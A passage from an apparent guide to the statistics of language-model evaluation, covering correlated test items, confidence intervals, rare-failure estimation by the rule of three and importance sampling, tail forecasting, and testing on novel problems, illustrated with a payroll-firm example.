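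All of this assumes that the runs are independent. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, reports a case where they weren't. Anand asked language models acting as judges to repeat their judgments, but the service between Anand and the models had stored the first responses and returned an identical copy 99.8% of the time. The judges looked perfectly consistent until Anand noticed the repeated response identifiers.

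### Variants from the same template

Suppose an evaluator generates ten variants from each of 100 templates and runs the model once on each variant. The 1,000 items are not 1,000 independent problems, since a model that misunderstands a template will probably fail most of its variants. The within-template correlation, ρ, measures how similar the results are within a template, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. With V variants per template, the variance of the score is larger than for the same number of independent items by a factor of

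1 + (V − 1)ρ

which statisticians call the design effect. If ρ is 0.5, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, and the 1,000 items carry as much information as 1,000/5.5, or about 182, independent ones. Even with unlimited variants, the 100 templates would never be worth more than 200 independent items.

The correlation can be higher than that in practice. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, the set of templates that Mirzadeh and colleagues built from grade-school questions, and found a ρ of 0.74. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates. In the second case, 95% intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time.

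The design effect predicted a roughly 2.8-fold increase in the standard deviation, somewhat less than Qiu measured. GSM-Symbolic has a limited number of templates, so a test that uses 100 of them covers much of the pool and varies less than the simple formula predicts.

Other groupings matter less. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 software projects, but the median correlation within a project was 0.034. Even so, Qiu found that 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

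Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for related questions. The evaluator subtracts the overall score from each item's score, adds up these differences within each family, and squares each family's total. With n items in all,

clustered standard error = √( sum of the squared family totals ) / n

If a family's items tend to succeed or fail together, their differences add up instead of canceling, and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 when he treated the questions as independent. On MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions in many languages, the clustered standard error was 1.62 points, compared with 0.86 when he treated the questions as independent.

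This method needs a fair number of families. Qiu tried a related method that estimates the error by repeatedly resampling whole templates. Its intervals contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates but only 85% with ten. An evaluator with few templates can instead estimate ρ from earlier data and multiply the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. On GSM-Symbolic, this raised the share of intervals containing the true score to between 93% and 98%.

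### Comparing two models

Two models tested on the same problems tend to get the same ones wrong, so an evaluator should compare them problem by problem. Suppose the payroll firm tests two models on the same 1,000 notes. One gets 976 right, the other gets 966 right, and both get 18 of the same notes wrong. If the firm treats the two scores as unrelated, the difference is 1.0 point with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the models might be equally good.

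But the two models disagree on only 22 notes. The first candidate is right on 16 of them and the second on six. A paired comparison takes the difference on each note and calculates the standard error of the average difference. This gives an interval of 0.1 to 1.9 points, which is modest evidence that the first candidate is better.

Repeated runs are often more useful in a paired comparison than for estimating one model's score, because pairing cancels much of the variation between problems but none of the luck in the runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that luck in the runs was typically the larger source of error. Without pairing or repeated runs, two typical models scoring near 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant. Either method alone lowers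 this to about 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Miller gives a formula for planning such a comparison. Let ω² be the variance between problems of the difference in the two models' success probabilities. To detect a true difference of δ 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, the evaluator needs about

M = 7.85 × ( ω² + E[p(1 − p)]/N for the first model + E[p(1 − p)]/N for the second ) / δ²

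Miller applies this to two models whose success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. He uses 1/9 for ω², but these assumptions give 1/12. With the correct value and no random variation between runs, detecting a difference of three percentage points takes 727 problems instead of his 969. With 198 problems, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 12.9 points to 6.8, close to the 13.2 and 7.5 he reports.

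Halving the difference δ to be detected quadruples the amount of data needed. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a two-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs, and a one-point gain about 36. The exact fourfold increase suggests that they accounted only for random variation between runs, so a gain detected this way might not hold on other tasks.

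### How much scores vary in practice

In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran 10 reasoning strategies and 12 models 30 times each on six tasks. A strategy here is a procedure for using a model, such as having it search through several partial solutions. On one question-answering task, the best strategy beat its closest rival in only 77% of paired runs, and the best model beat its closest rival in 88%. If someone ran each of the two strategies once, there would be roughly a one-in-four chance that the better one would not win.

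They also broke down the variance of the scores on individual items. About three quarters came from identifiable factors, mainly how hard the items were and which systems did well on which tasks and items. Differences between whole runs accounted for only 1.2% of the variance for strategies and 0.6% for models, but these figures cover only cases where a run does better or worse across a whole benchmark. A model that solves an item in one run and fails it in the next adds mostly to the unexplained quarter of the variance, so the low percentages don't show that rerunning a test hardly matters.

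On a short test, luck in individual runs can noticeably change a model's score. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine small models with 20 random seeds each, one run per seed. One of their benchmarks, AIME 2024, has only 30 questions, so each question is worth 3.3 points. They report a standard deviation between seeds of 5 to 15 points. The upper figure is probably a range between seeds, because independent runs on 30 questions can't have a true standard deviation above 9.1 points, and their main results table lists none above 9.0.

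They recommend at least ten seeds for tests this small. This is good advice, but it leaves most of the uncertainty about how a model would score on new problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7% over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between seeds. For these 30 questions alone, the standard error of that average is 4.8/√10, or about 1.5 points. If the questions were a random sample from a larger population of similar ones, the standard error for that population would be about 6.9 points, and unlimited seeds would reduce it only to about 6.7.

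Even the smaller error was large enough to erase some published gains. The OpenRS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks from further training of the same DeepSeek model. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the three OpenRS models and found no significant improvement, with scores between 28.9% and 31.3% on AIME 2024. DeepScaleR, another model trained from the same starting point, kept a clear advantage at 37.0%.

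Changing the temperature could also change a model's accuracy by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computer clusters changed its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points, even when scores were averaged over several seeds. The evaluation software may matter too. One model scored 22.2% with one package and 17.7% with another, but these were averages of only three seeds, so the gap could easily be chance. Running a model more times in the same setup won't reveal any of these effects.

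Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always pick the most likely word, but runs still differ in practice because the computations vary slightly. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores at temperature zero still varied between runs, and one agent's average fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero, each of those chances becomes 0 or 1. This removes the variation between runs but triples the variance between questions, τ², from 1/12 to 1/4, so a test with one run per question is no more precise than before.

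If another language model grades the answers, its biases add an error that more problems or runs can't remove. Anand studied judges that rated answers on a numerical scale. On one set of open-ended questions, two judges and 30 questions gave scores as reliable as one judge and 77 questions. With a single judge, no number of questions was enough to reach a slightly higher reliability target. Exact checks, like the payroll firm's comparison with the correct pay, avoid this problem.

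Readers often can't tell how much any of this affected a published score. Anand audited 628 papers and found that fewer than one in four stated whether the evaluation had been run more than once.

### When the usual interval fails

The usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that evaluators shouldn't rely on this approximation with fewer than a few hundred items. In their simulations with 100 independent questions and true accuracies spread evenly from 0 to 1, the intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time.

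The approximation is worse when the true success rate is close to 0 or 1, as it is for many current models. If the payroll firm tested model A on 100 random notes, it would have a 9% chance of seeing no errors. The estimated standard error would then be zero, so the interval would run from 100% to 100%. Across many such tests, the intervals would contain the true success rate of 97.6% only about 91% of the time.

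The opposite problem is an interval that extends past 100%. If a model gets 19 of 20 notes right, the usual interval runs from 85% to 105%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval instead, which stays between 0 and 1 and doesn't shrink to nothing when every answer is right. With n independent results, an observed success rate of s, and z = 1.96, it is

( s + z²/(2n) ± z √( s(1 − s)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

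For 19 successes out of 20, this gives an interval of 76% to 99%. They also recommend a simple Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every success rate as equally likely and then updates on the results. Both methods assume independent items with one result each, so an evaluator can't count repeated runs or variants as separate problems.

Uncertainty is harder to estimate on small tests with related items or paired comparisons. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered standard errors and resampling the observed results also gave intervals that were too narrow. Bayesian models that explicitly represent the clusters or the pairing worked best, though the simulated data closely matched those models. The payroll firm would do better to collect more notes where possible.

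## Estimating rare failures

The payroll firm can study rare problems, such as notes that correct an earlier week, by testing more of them. Rare failures are harder to study because nobody knows in advance which notes will cause them. Suppose the firm buys a newer model, model B, which gets 99.99% of all notes right. Model B may have a tiny chance of failing on every note, or it may fail often on a few unusual notes and never on the rest. The firm can't oversample the notes that cause failures until it knows what they have in common.

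Small differences between high scores also matter more than they seem to. In a million runs, a model with 99.9% accuracy fails 1,000 times, while one with 99.999% accuracy fails ten times. Yet the first model would have about a 90% chance of a perfect score on a test of 100 notes.

### The rule of three

Suppose model B reads n randomly drawn notes, once each, and gets them all right. If its failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

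(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons for judging reports of operations without complications. They credited the formula to Hanley and applied it to samples of more than 30.

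After 1,000 notes without an error, the firm can put the 95% upper bound on the error rate at about 0.3%. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 notes without an error. At 99% confidence, the bound after n notes without an error is about 4.6/n instead of 3/n. If the model makes one error, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the firm needs about 474,000 notes to reach 1 in 100,000.

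Running the model on 300,000 notes would cost $12,000 at $0.04 a run, and paying a clerk $4 a note to work out the correct pay would cost another $1.2 million. The firm receives about 52,000 notes a year, so collecting that many would take almost six years. Running the model six times on each of 50,000 notes wouldn't solve this, because repeated runs don't count as new notes. Templates can supply more notes, but the bound then applies only to the kinds they produce. Errors in the answer key would also have to be much rarer than 1 in 100,000, or someone would have to recheck every apparent failure.

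The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. If the firm initially considers every failure rate equally likely, then after n clean runs it should expect a rate of 1/(n + 2), about a third of the bound. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using upper bounds out of caution can lead to worse decisions later. For example, the firm might reject a model with a bound of 0.3% in favor of a clerk who errs on 0.2% of notes, even though the model's expected rate is 0.1%.

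### The limits of failure-free testing

Software engineers met this problem in aircraft, where some equipment must fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) found that someone with no prior belief about a system, who sees it run for t hours without failing, should give it only a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failing. That person would need to see a billion hours without a failure to give even odds of a billion more. In another of their examples, if engineers need a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand, they essentially have to believe the million-hour figure before the test begins.

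Butler and Finelli (1993) reached a similar conclusion from expected test times in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system that should have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average to occur.

Both papers also examined ways around the problem. Engineers can fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with a program whose failure rate per input had fallen from 98% to 0.08%. The trend would reach their target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. A development method's good track record doesn't help enough either. On Littlewood and Strigini's assumptions, a method that has succeeded in all ten past projects has only an 11 in 12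 chance of succeeding in the next.

A third approach is to have several teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote. If the versions failed independently, a few mediocre ones would make a highly reliable system. But Littlewood and Strigini report that experiments found much smaller gains than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are hard for every version. Similarly, Pan and colleagues cite evidence that AI agents built on the same model often fail together, so evaluators can't multiply the agents' failure rates to estimate how often they all fail.

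The argument is strongest for systems that must respond many times a second. Butler and Finelli note an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. Payroll is closer to this exception than to flight control, because the firm can run the model on thousands of notes in parallel.

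Computers have also become much faster. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), the same two authors accept that very long simulated tests are now feasible, but they add that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment works and whether the program that judges the answers is right. They also deny having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as 1 failure in 10,000. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the confidence required.

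*Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains another partial answer, which Littlewood and John Rushby found in the design of the system. Suppose two safety devices can each shut down a reactor. One is complex and fails on 1 demand in 1,000. The other is so simple that engineers give it a 99% chance of having no faults. The chance that both fail on a demand is then at most 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000. The payroll firm has no such backup, because nobody can write a simple, possibly fault-free program that reads informal notes.

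### Sampling where failures are likely

Importance sampling can make a test much more efficient if the evaluator has some idea where the failures are. The evaluator tests more problems from the areas where failures are likely, then gives each failure there less weight to correct for the oversampling.

Suppose one note in 1,000 describes a shift that runs past midnight into a new pay week. Model B fails on 10% of these overnight notes and never on the others, so its overall failure rate is 0.001 × 0.1, or 0.0001. In a random sample of 10,000 notes, the firm would expect one failure and would have a 37% chance of seeing none. The standard error would be 0.0001, as large as the failure rate.

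The firm instead fills half of the sample with overnight notes. They are now 500 times as common as in actual use, so each failure on one counts as 1/500 of a failure. In general, the weight of a note x is

weight(x) = probability of drawing x in actual use / probability of drawing x in the test

and the estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of all failed notes, divided by the number of notes tested. About 500 of the 5,000 overnight notes will fail, which gives 500 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.0001. The standard error is now about 0.0000044. A simple random sample would have to contain more than five million notes to be as precise.

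Suppose model B also fails on 1 in 100,000 of the ordinary notes, which raises its true failure rate to 0.00011. The 5,000 ordinary notes in the test have only a 5% chance of including such a failure, so the firm will usually get an estimate near 0.0001. When an ordinary failure does appear, it has a weight of almost 2 and roughly triples the estimate. The estimate is still right on average, but the saving shrinks from more than 500-fold to about fivefold. The estimate would be biased if the test could never draw some of the notes that model B can fail on.

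Researchers can apply the same idea to a model's outputs instead of its inputs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method requires access to the model's internals and output probabilities, which users of commercial models often lack. Rewording a request could change the risk by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to the risk for another.

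### Searching for the failures

The payroll firm already knew to look at overnight shifts, but in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) wanted to estimate failure rates without knowing in advance what caused the failures. They wrote nine templates based on GSM-Symbolic, a collection of adjustable grade-school math problems. Each template can produce roughly 100,000 different questions. One asks how many teaspoons of sugar went into a drink, given the ratio of sugar to water and the total amount. The name, the drink and three numbers vary between questions.

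The evaluation covered Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b at its low reasoning setting, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A model answered each question between 4 and 24 times. Its most common answer counted as its final one, and a tie counted as a failure. Using the most common answer removes many random errors, so the remaining failures tend to come from questions the model gets wrong repeatedly.

To find these questions, Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, which gradually learns a better distribution to sample from:

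1. Give every value of every blank the same probability.
2. Draw a batch of questions, collect the model's votes and keep the questions it failed. If it failed none, draw another batch from the same distribution.
3. For each blank, calculate how often each value appears among the failures. Weight the failures as in importance sampling, so that a value doesn't look dangerous merely because the search drew it more often.
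4. Move each blank's probabilities a tenth of the way toward these shares.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a total of ten rounds.
6. Mix the learned distribution with the original uniform one, which supplies between 10% and 50% of the draws. Every question then keeps some chance of being drawn, and no single failure can have an enormous weight.
7. Draw questions from the mixture and estimate the failure rate by importance sampling.

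In the sugar template, for example, the water part of the ratio can be any whole number from 1 to 15, so each value starts with a probability of 6.7%. The value was 1 in 86% of Qwen's failures. If that share were the same in every batch, ten rounds would raise the probability of drawing a 1 to about 58%.

The search is useful when failures are concentrated like this. Kim and colleagues describe three cases in which a single value accounted for most of a model's failures.

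| Model | Value | Share of questions | Share of failures | Example of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | One part water | 6.7% | 86% | Converts the cup of water to teaspoons |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2/7 of the balls are blue | 3.2% | 82% | Calculates 2/7 of 84 as 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | A field of 35 hectares or square yards | 11.1% | 81% | Multiplies 35 by 43 incorrectly |

The arithmetic errors are clear failures. The sugar question is less fair because it adds teaspoons of sugar to cups of water, which could lead a model to convert the units. Even so, Qwen got the conversion wrong, treating a cup as 16 teaspoons instead of 48.

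Kim and colleagues compared how many votes their method and uniform sampling needed for an equally narrow interval. The reductions ranged from none to 156-fold, and in one setting their method needed about 5% more votes. Most reductions were more than twofold. The 156-fold reduction came from Gemini on the field template with 16 answers per vote. With four answers per vote on the same template, the reduction almost disappeared, and no other template gave more than a 17-fold reduction.

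The method worked poorly when failures were common or scattered. The table shows estimated failure rates on six of the templates, with 16 answers per vote.

| Template | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | gpt-oss-20b | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish and remoras | 0.0614% | 0.0254% | 0.0328% |
| Dice | 7.21% | 2.55% | 0.335% |
| Popcorn | 4.47% | 0.371% | 2.59% |
| Fruit field | 0.308% | No failures | 0.0953% |
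| Juggling balls | 0.114% | 0.0517% | No failures |
| Objects on trays | No failures | 0.161% | No failures |

On the fish template, all three models are more than 99.9% accurate, but Qwen fails 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss. The 99% intervals for their failure rates are far apart, so the difference is not sampling noise. An ordinary benchmark could hardly detect this difference. But gpt-oss isn't more reliable in general, since Gemini does better on dice and both other models do better on trays.

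### What the search can miss

All of these rates depend on giving every value in a template the same weight. Excluding 1 from the water part's range of 1 to 15 would have removed 86% of Qwen's failures on the sugar template. An evaluator who knows how often each value comes up in use can weight the values in the formula by those frequencies instead. The rates also describe voted answers from three fairly small models. Reducing the number of answers per vote from 16 to 4 raised Qwen's failure rate on the fish template from 0.0614% to 0.150%. Single answers fail more often and less predictably, and Kim and colleagues expect their method to help less with them.

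Kim and colleagues simulated the savings. They collected 16 to 40 answers to each question, then repeatedly drew votes from these stored answers to make so many trials practical. They tried many batch sizes and reported the best results among settings whose intervals contained the true rate about 99% of the time. Someone testing a new model doesn't know the true rate and can't choose the settings this way, so the real savings would probably be smaller.

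Reusing answers also affects the results with no failures. Kim and colleagues report an upper bound of 0.00053% on the failure rate in these cases, based on a million votes. But with 16 answers per vote, Qwen had only one independent vote for each of about 100,000 questions on the tray template. Counting only those votes gives an upper bound of about 0.005%, roughly ten times as high.

The search also starts from ordinary random questions and can't improve on random sampling until it finds a failure. If a model fails on 1 question in 100,000, finding the first failure takes about 100,000 votes on average. The lowest failure rate the paper estimates is 0.017%, or 99.983% accuracy, which is short of the "five nines" (99.999%) in its title.

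Finding one group of failures can make it easier to miss another. Suppose an evaluator draws 100,000 questions after the search, 10,000 from the uniform distribution and the rest from a region where the model often fails. Suppose also that the search missed a second group, which makes up 1 in 50,000 questions and which the model always fails. The 10,000 uniform draws have an 82% chance of missing this group, compared with 14% if all 100,000 draws had been uniform. If they miss it, the estimate will be too low, and the interval may be misleadingly narrow because its width depends on the failures in the sample.

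The evaluator can guard against this by applying the rule of three to the 10,000 uniform draws. If they include no failures outside the known region, the rate of such failures is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. This bound is much looser than the narrow interval, but it doesn't depend on how well the search worked.

### Extrapolating from small tests

Another approach is to measure how close a model comes to failing on a small sample, then extrapolate to a larger one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this for harmful behavior in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each input, they estimated the probability that the model would misbehave, which can be above zero even if the model behaved well in every test. They then used the highest of these probabilities to forecast the highest among many more inputs.

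Suppose the payroll firm finds that one note in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁴ (0.01%), and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻³ (0.1%). The exponent has shrunk in size by a quarter, from −4 to −3. If it shrinks by another quarter each time the notes become ten times rarer, one note in 10,000 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻²·²⁵, or about 0.6%, and one in 100,000 has a probability of at least 2%.

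Jones and colleagues fitted this kind of pattern to the ten highest results. They transformed each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and assumed that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of inputs above a given score falls linearly as the score rises, a pattern called a Gumbel tail. The method also assumes that the test inputs come from the same distribution as inputs in actual use.

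In Jones and colleagues' main tests on misuse, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed all the scores followed a normal distribution. The simpler method lets ordinary inputs determine the shape of the tail, though these may bear little relation to the worst inputs. The researchers never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, because checking larger extrapolations would have been too expensive.

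The method performed worse in a later test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to real user prompts labeled toxic in a dataset, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested.

They explain that this can happen when a rare kind of input is missing from the test. Suppose one payroll note in 20,000 is written in a code that model B can't read. A test of 1,000 notes has a 95% chance of including none, so the firm would fit its line only to other kinds of notes. A year's 52,000 notes would include two or three in code. The forecast can also fail if the tail curves, even when the test includes every kind of input. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst results follow the line more closely. This cut the squared forecast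 error on the toxic prompts to about a third, but a firm that buys a finished model usually can't retrain it.

Other methods use repeated runs on the same problems to forecast pass@k for a larger k than anyone has tested. An evaluator can apply them to rare failures by counting failures instead of successes. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) compares several of these methods. The most common one fits a straight line to pass@k and k on logarithmic scales. Kazdan and colleagues object that the pattern at small k may not hold at large k, and that the points are not independent because they come from the same runs.

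They instead fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve with two parameters, to the spread of success probabilities across problems. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) derives what this curve implies for large k:

share of problems still unsolved after k runs ≈ constant × k^(−α)

The parameter α describes how many problems have success probabilities near zero. If α is 0.5, increasing the number of runs a hundredfold cuts the unsolved share to a tenth. Kazdan and colleagues' forecasts were at least as accurate as those of earlier methods in every comparison they made, but the forecasts depend on the assumption that one smooth curve describes even the hardest problems.

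| Method | Assumption about the tail |
|---|---|
| Gumbel tail | The highest scores follow a straight line that continues beyond the test |
| Normal distribution of scores | Ordinary inputs determine how extreme the worst ones are |
| Straight line for pass@k | The trend at small k continues at large k |
| Beta distribution | One smooth curve describes all success probabilities, including those near zero |

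Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, calculated how much these forecasts depend on their assumptions. One run per problem reveals only the average success probability. Two runs also reveal how much the probabilities vary, and each further run adds one more fact about their distribution. Testing more problems makes the estimates more precise but doesn't add new facts. Many different distributions would therefore produce the same results with 16 runs per problem but different results with 1,000.

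Singh and Singh used existing data with 10,000 runs per problem. In four cases, they calculated the range of values that 16 runs per problem would allow for the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 runs. Depending on the case, the highest possible value was from 1.5 to more than 2,600 times the lowest. With 64 runs per problem, the range narrowed to about 3% for two models on competition mathematics.

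On a set of 127 grade-school problems, the beta distribution underestimated the share of unsolved problems by a factor of at least 85. The model solved one problem in only 13 of 10,000 runs and every other problem in more than 20% of runs. A curve that fitted the 126 easier problems gave almost no probability to a success rate as low as the hard problem's.

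## Testing on novel problems

The payroll firm limited its claim to kinds of notes that it had received before. Suppose it signs a contract next spring that pays double for work on Sundays. Last year's file contains no notes involving this rule, so they have a weight of zero in every average the firm has calculated, and it has no estimate of how often its model gets them right. More testing on old notes won't help, because even 300,000 of them without an error would only put an upper bound on the failure rate for notes like those.

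### How often unseen kinds turn up

The firm can at least estimate how many future requests will be of kinds missing from its log. The Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the number of kinds that appear exactly once:

share of future requests of unseen kinds ≈ kinds that appear exactly once / requests in the log

If 30 kinds of request appear exactly once in a log of 1,000 requests, the estimated chance that the next request will be of a new kind is 3%. The estimate comes from treating each logged request in turn as the next one to arrive. Its kind is missing from the other 999 requests only if that kind appeared once in the full log, which is true of 30 of the 1,000 requests.

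Suppose the model succeeds on 98% of requests of known kinds. Its success rate on unseen kinds could be anything from 0 to 1, so its overall success rate lies between these limits:

lowest: 0.97 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0 = 0.951

highest: 0.97 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 1 = 0.981

These limits assume that future requests come independently from the same distribution as the log. The estimate therefore covers kinds of request that were always possible but rare, not a change like the Sunday contract. The firm must also decide what counts as a kind before it looks at the log. If it treated every request as its own kind, the estimate would be 100%. Finally, the 98% must be an average over all the known kinds, weighted by how often each arrives. This includes the 30 kinds with one request each, about which the firm knows very little.

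The 3% is uncertain too. If another ten kinds appear exactly twice, its standard error is about √(30 + 2 × 10) / 1,000, or 0.7 percentage points. The true share could be 4.4%, two standard errors higher, which would reduce the lower limit to 93.7%.

### Four ways for a problem to be new

To narrow the range between the limits, the firm has to test the model on problems unlike the ones in its log. These problems can be new in several ways.

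| What is new | Payroll example |
|---|---|
| Only the item | A note that a supervisor writes next month about an ordinary week |
| The size | A correction that covers 30 weeks instead of one |
| The combination of methods | A correction to a week in which the employee also worked a second job |
| The method | A contract that pays overtime only for hours beyond 160 in four weeks |

A model can't have memorized the answer to a problem that nobody had written when its training ended. Testing on such problems can expose recall, but it doesn't show how the model handles larger or stranger ones. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) compares results on two years of AIME, a yearly mathematics competition. People did better on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones, while models did worse, which suggests that the models had seen some of the older questions. With so few questions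 a year, chance could also explain the difference.

Outsiders rarely know what a frontier model was trained on, so they can't be sure that a problem is new to it. For this reason, *COGITAO* (2025), a set of visual puzzles for testing models against a known training set, could not include frontier models in its main design. Evaluators can partly avoid this uncertainty by training a model on problems they choose and then testing it on different ones.

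### Larger, combined and transformed problems

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, used this approach to study the last three kinds of novelty in the table. They wrote 40 templates in six areas of mathematics, with programs that generate the problems and compute the answers. Each template has a measure of size, such as the number of sides of a polygon. They call their three tests exploratory, compositional and transformative, following Margaret Boden's work on creativity.

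An exploratory test uses larger versions of the problems a model was trained on. For example, a model trained to count the rectangles whose sides lie on the sides and diagonals of an octagon must then count them in a dodecagon.

In a compositional test, the model is trained on two skills separately and then given a problem that requires both. For example, it is trained to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and, separately, to find the roots of polynomials. It is then tested on finding the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factor as (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1.

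In a transformative test, the method the model practiced in training fails or becomes too slow to use. During training, the model might count the five-letter words made from three c's, two a's and two t's, which it can do by working through the cases by number of c's to get 130. The test problem is to count the words of length n when there are n − 1 copies of each of three letters. Working through cases doesn't work for a general n. But with unlimited letters there would be 3ⁿ words, and only three of those use the same letter n times, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

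Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, by reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems for each test. In the exploratory tests, they trained it on the two lowest difficulty levels. On logic puzzles, its accuracy started at 30% and rose by 61 percentage points on problems of the sizes used in training and by 53 points on larger ones. On geometry problems, it rose by 31 points on the training sizes but only 8 on larger ones. Training on a wider range of sizes didn't always help. After training on levels 1 to 4 of the highest-common-factor problems, the model solved 3% at level 5, the same as before.

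Training improved accuracy less on compositional problems, which combine two skills. It raised accuracy on one polygon task by nearly 70 points, from 13%, but added little on most combined problems and nothing on those that joined common factors with polynomial roots. Accuracy on the two pairs of skills that improved most rose by 7.5 and 15 points.

Sun and colleagues conclude that models with both skills usually fail to integrate them. But even a model that combines skills perfectly will do worse on problems that need both skills than on problems that need only one. If it succeeds at each skill 70% of the time and its errors are independent, it should solve about 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of the combined problems. Some of the skills in their study were also still weak after training. Accuracy on one pattern-matching task rose only from 6% to 22%. An evaluator should compare the score on combined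 problems with the product of the scores on each skill, because only a score below that product is evidence that the model has trouble combining skills.

In the transformative tests, accuracy often stayed at 0%. On matrix rank problems, training raised accuracy by 56 points on familiar problems but lowered it from 70% to 40% on problems that needed another method. The model had apparently learned to use the practiced method even where it didn't work. This is a useful warning about narrow training, but we can't infer much about what larger models can do from a small model that has just practiced 1,000 similar problems.

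The study tested larger models only by varying problem size. DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini attempted 100 problems at each level, and their accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero as the problems grew. On one family of problems, pass@k rose close to 100% at the lower levels with dozens of attempts but stayed at zero at level 6.

All four models are from early 2025. More recent evidence on new methods comes from open problems, which have no published solution to recall. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol has solved several, including the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing question about networks. Solving an open problem shows that a model can go beyond known solutions, but not how often it can do so.

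### Familiar problems with a different solution

Evaluators who can't train the model can alter a well-known problem so that its usual solution no longer works. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) does this with 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a dataset of competition math problems. It includes two new versions of each problem: a simple one that the original method still solves, which acts as a control, and a hard one that requires a different method.

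All the models did worse on the hard versions. Many errors came from applying a memorized technique without checking whether it still fit the problem. Showing a model the original problem and its solution could make this worse.

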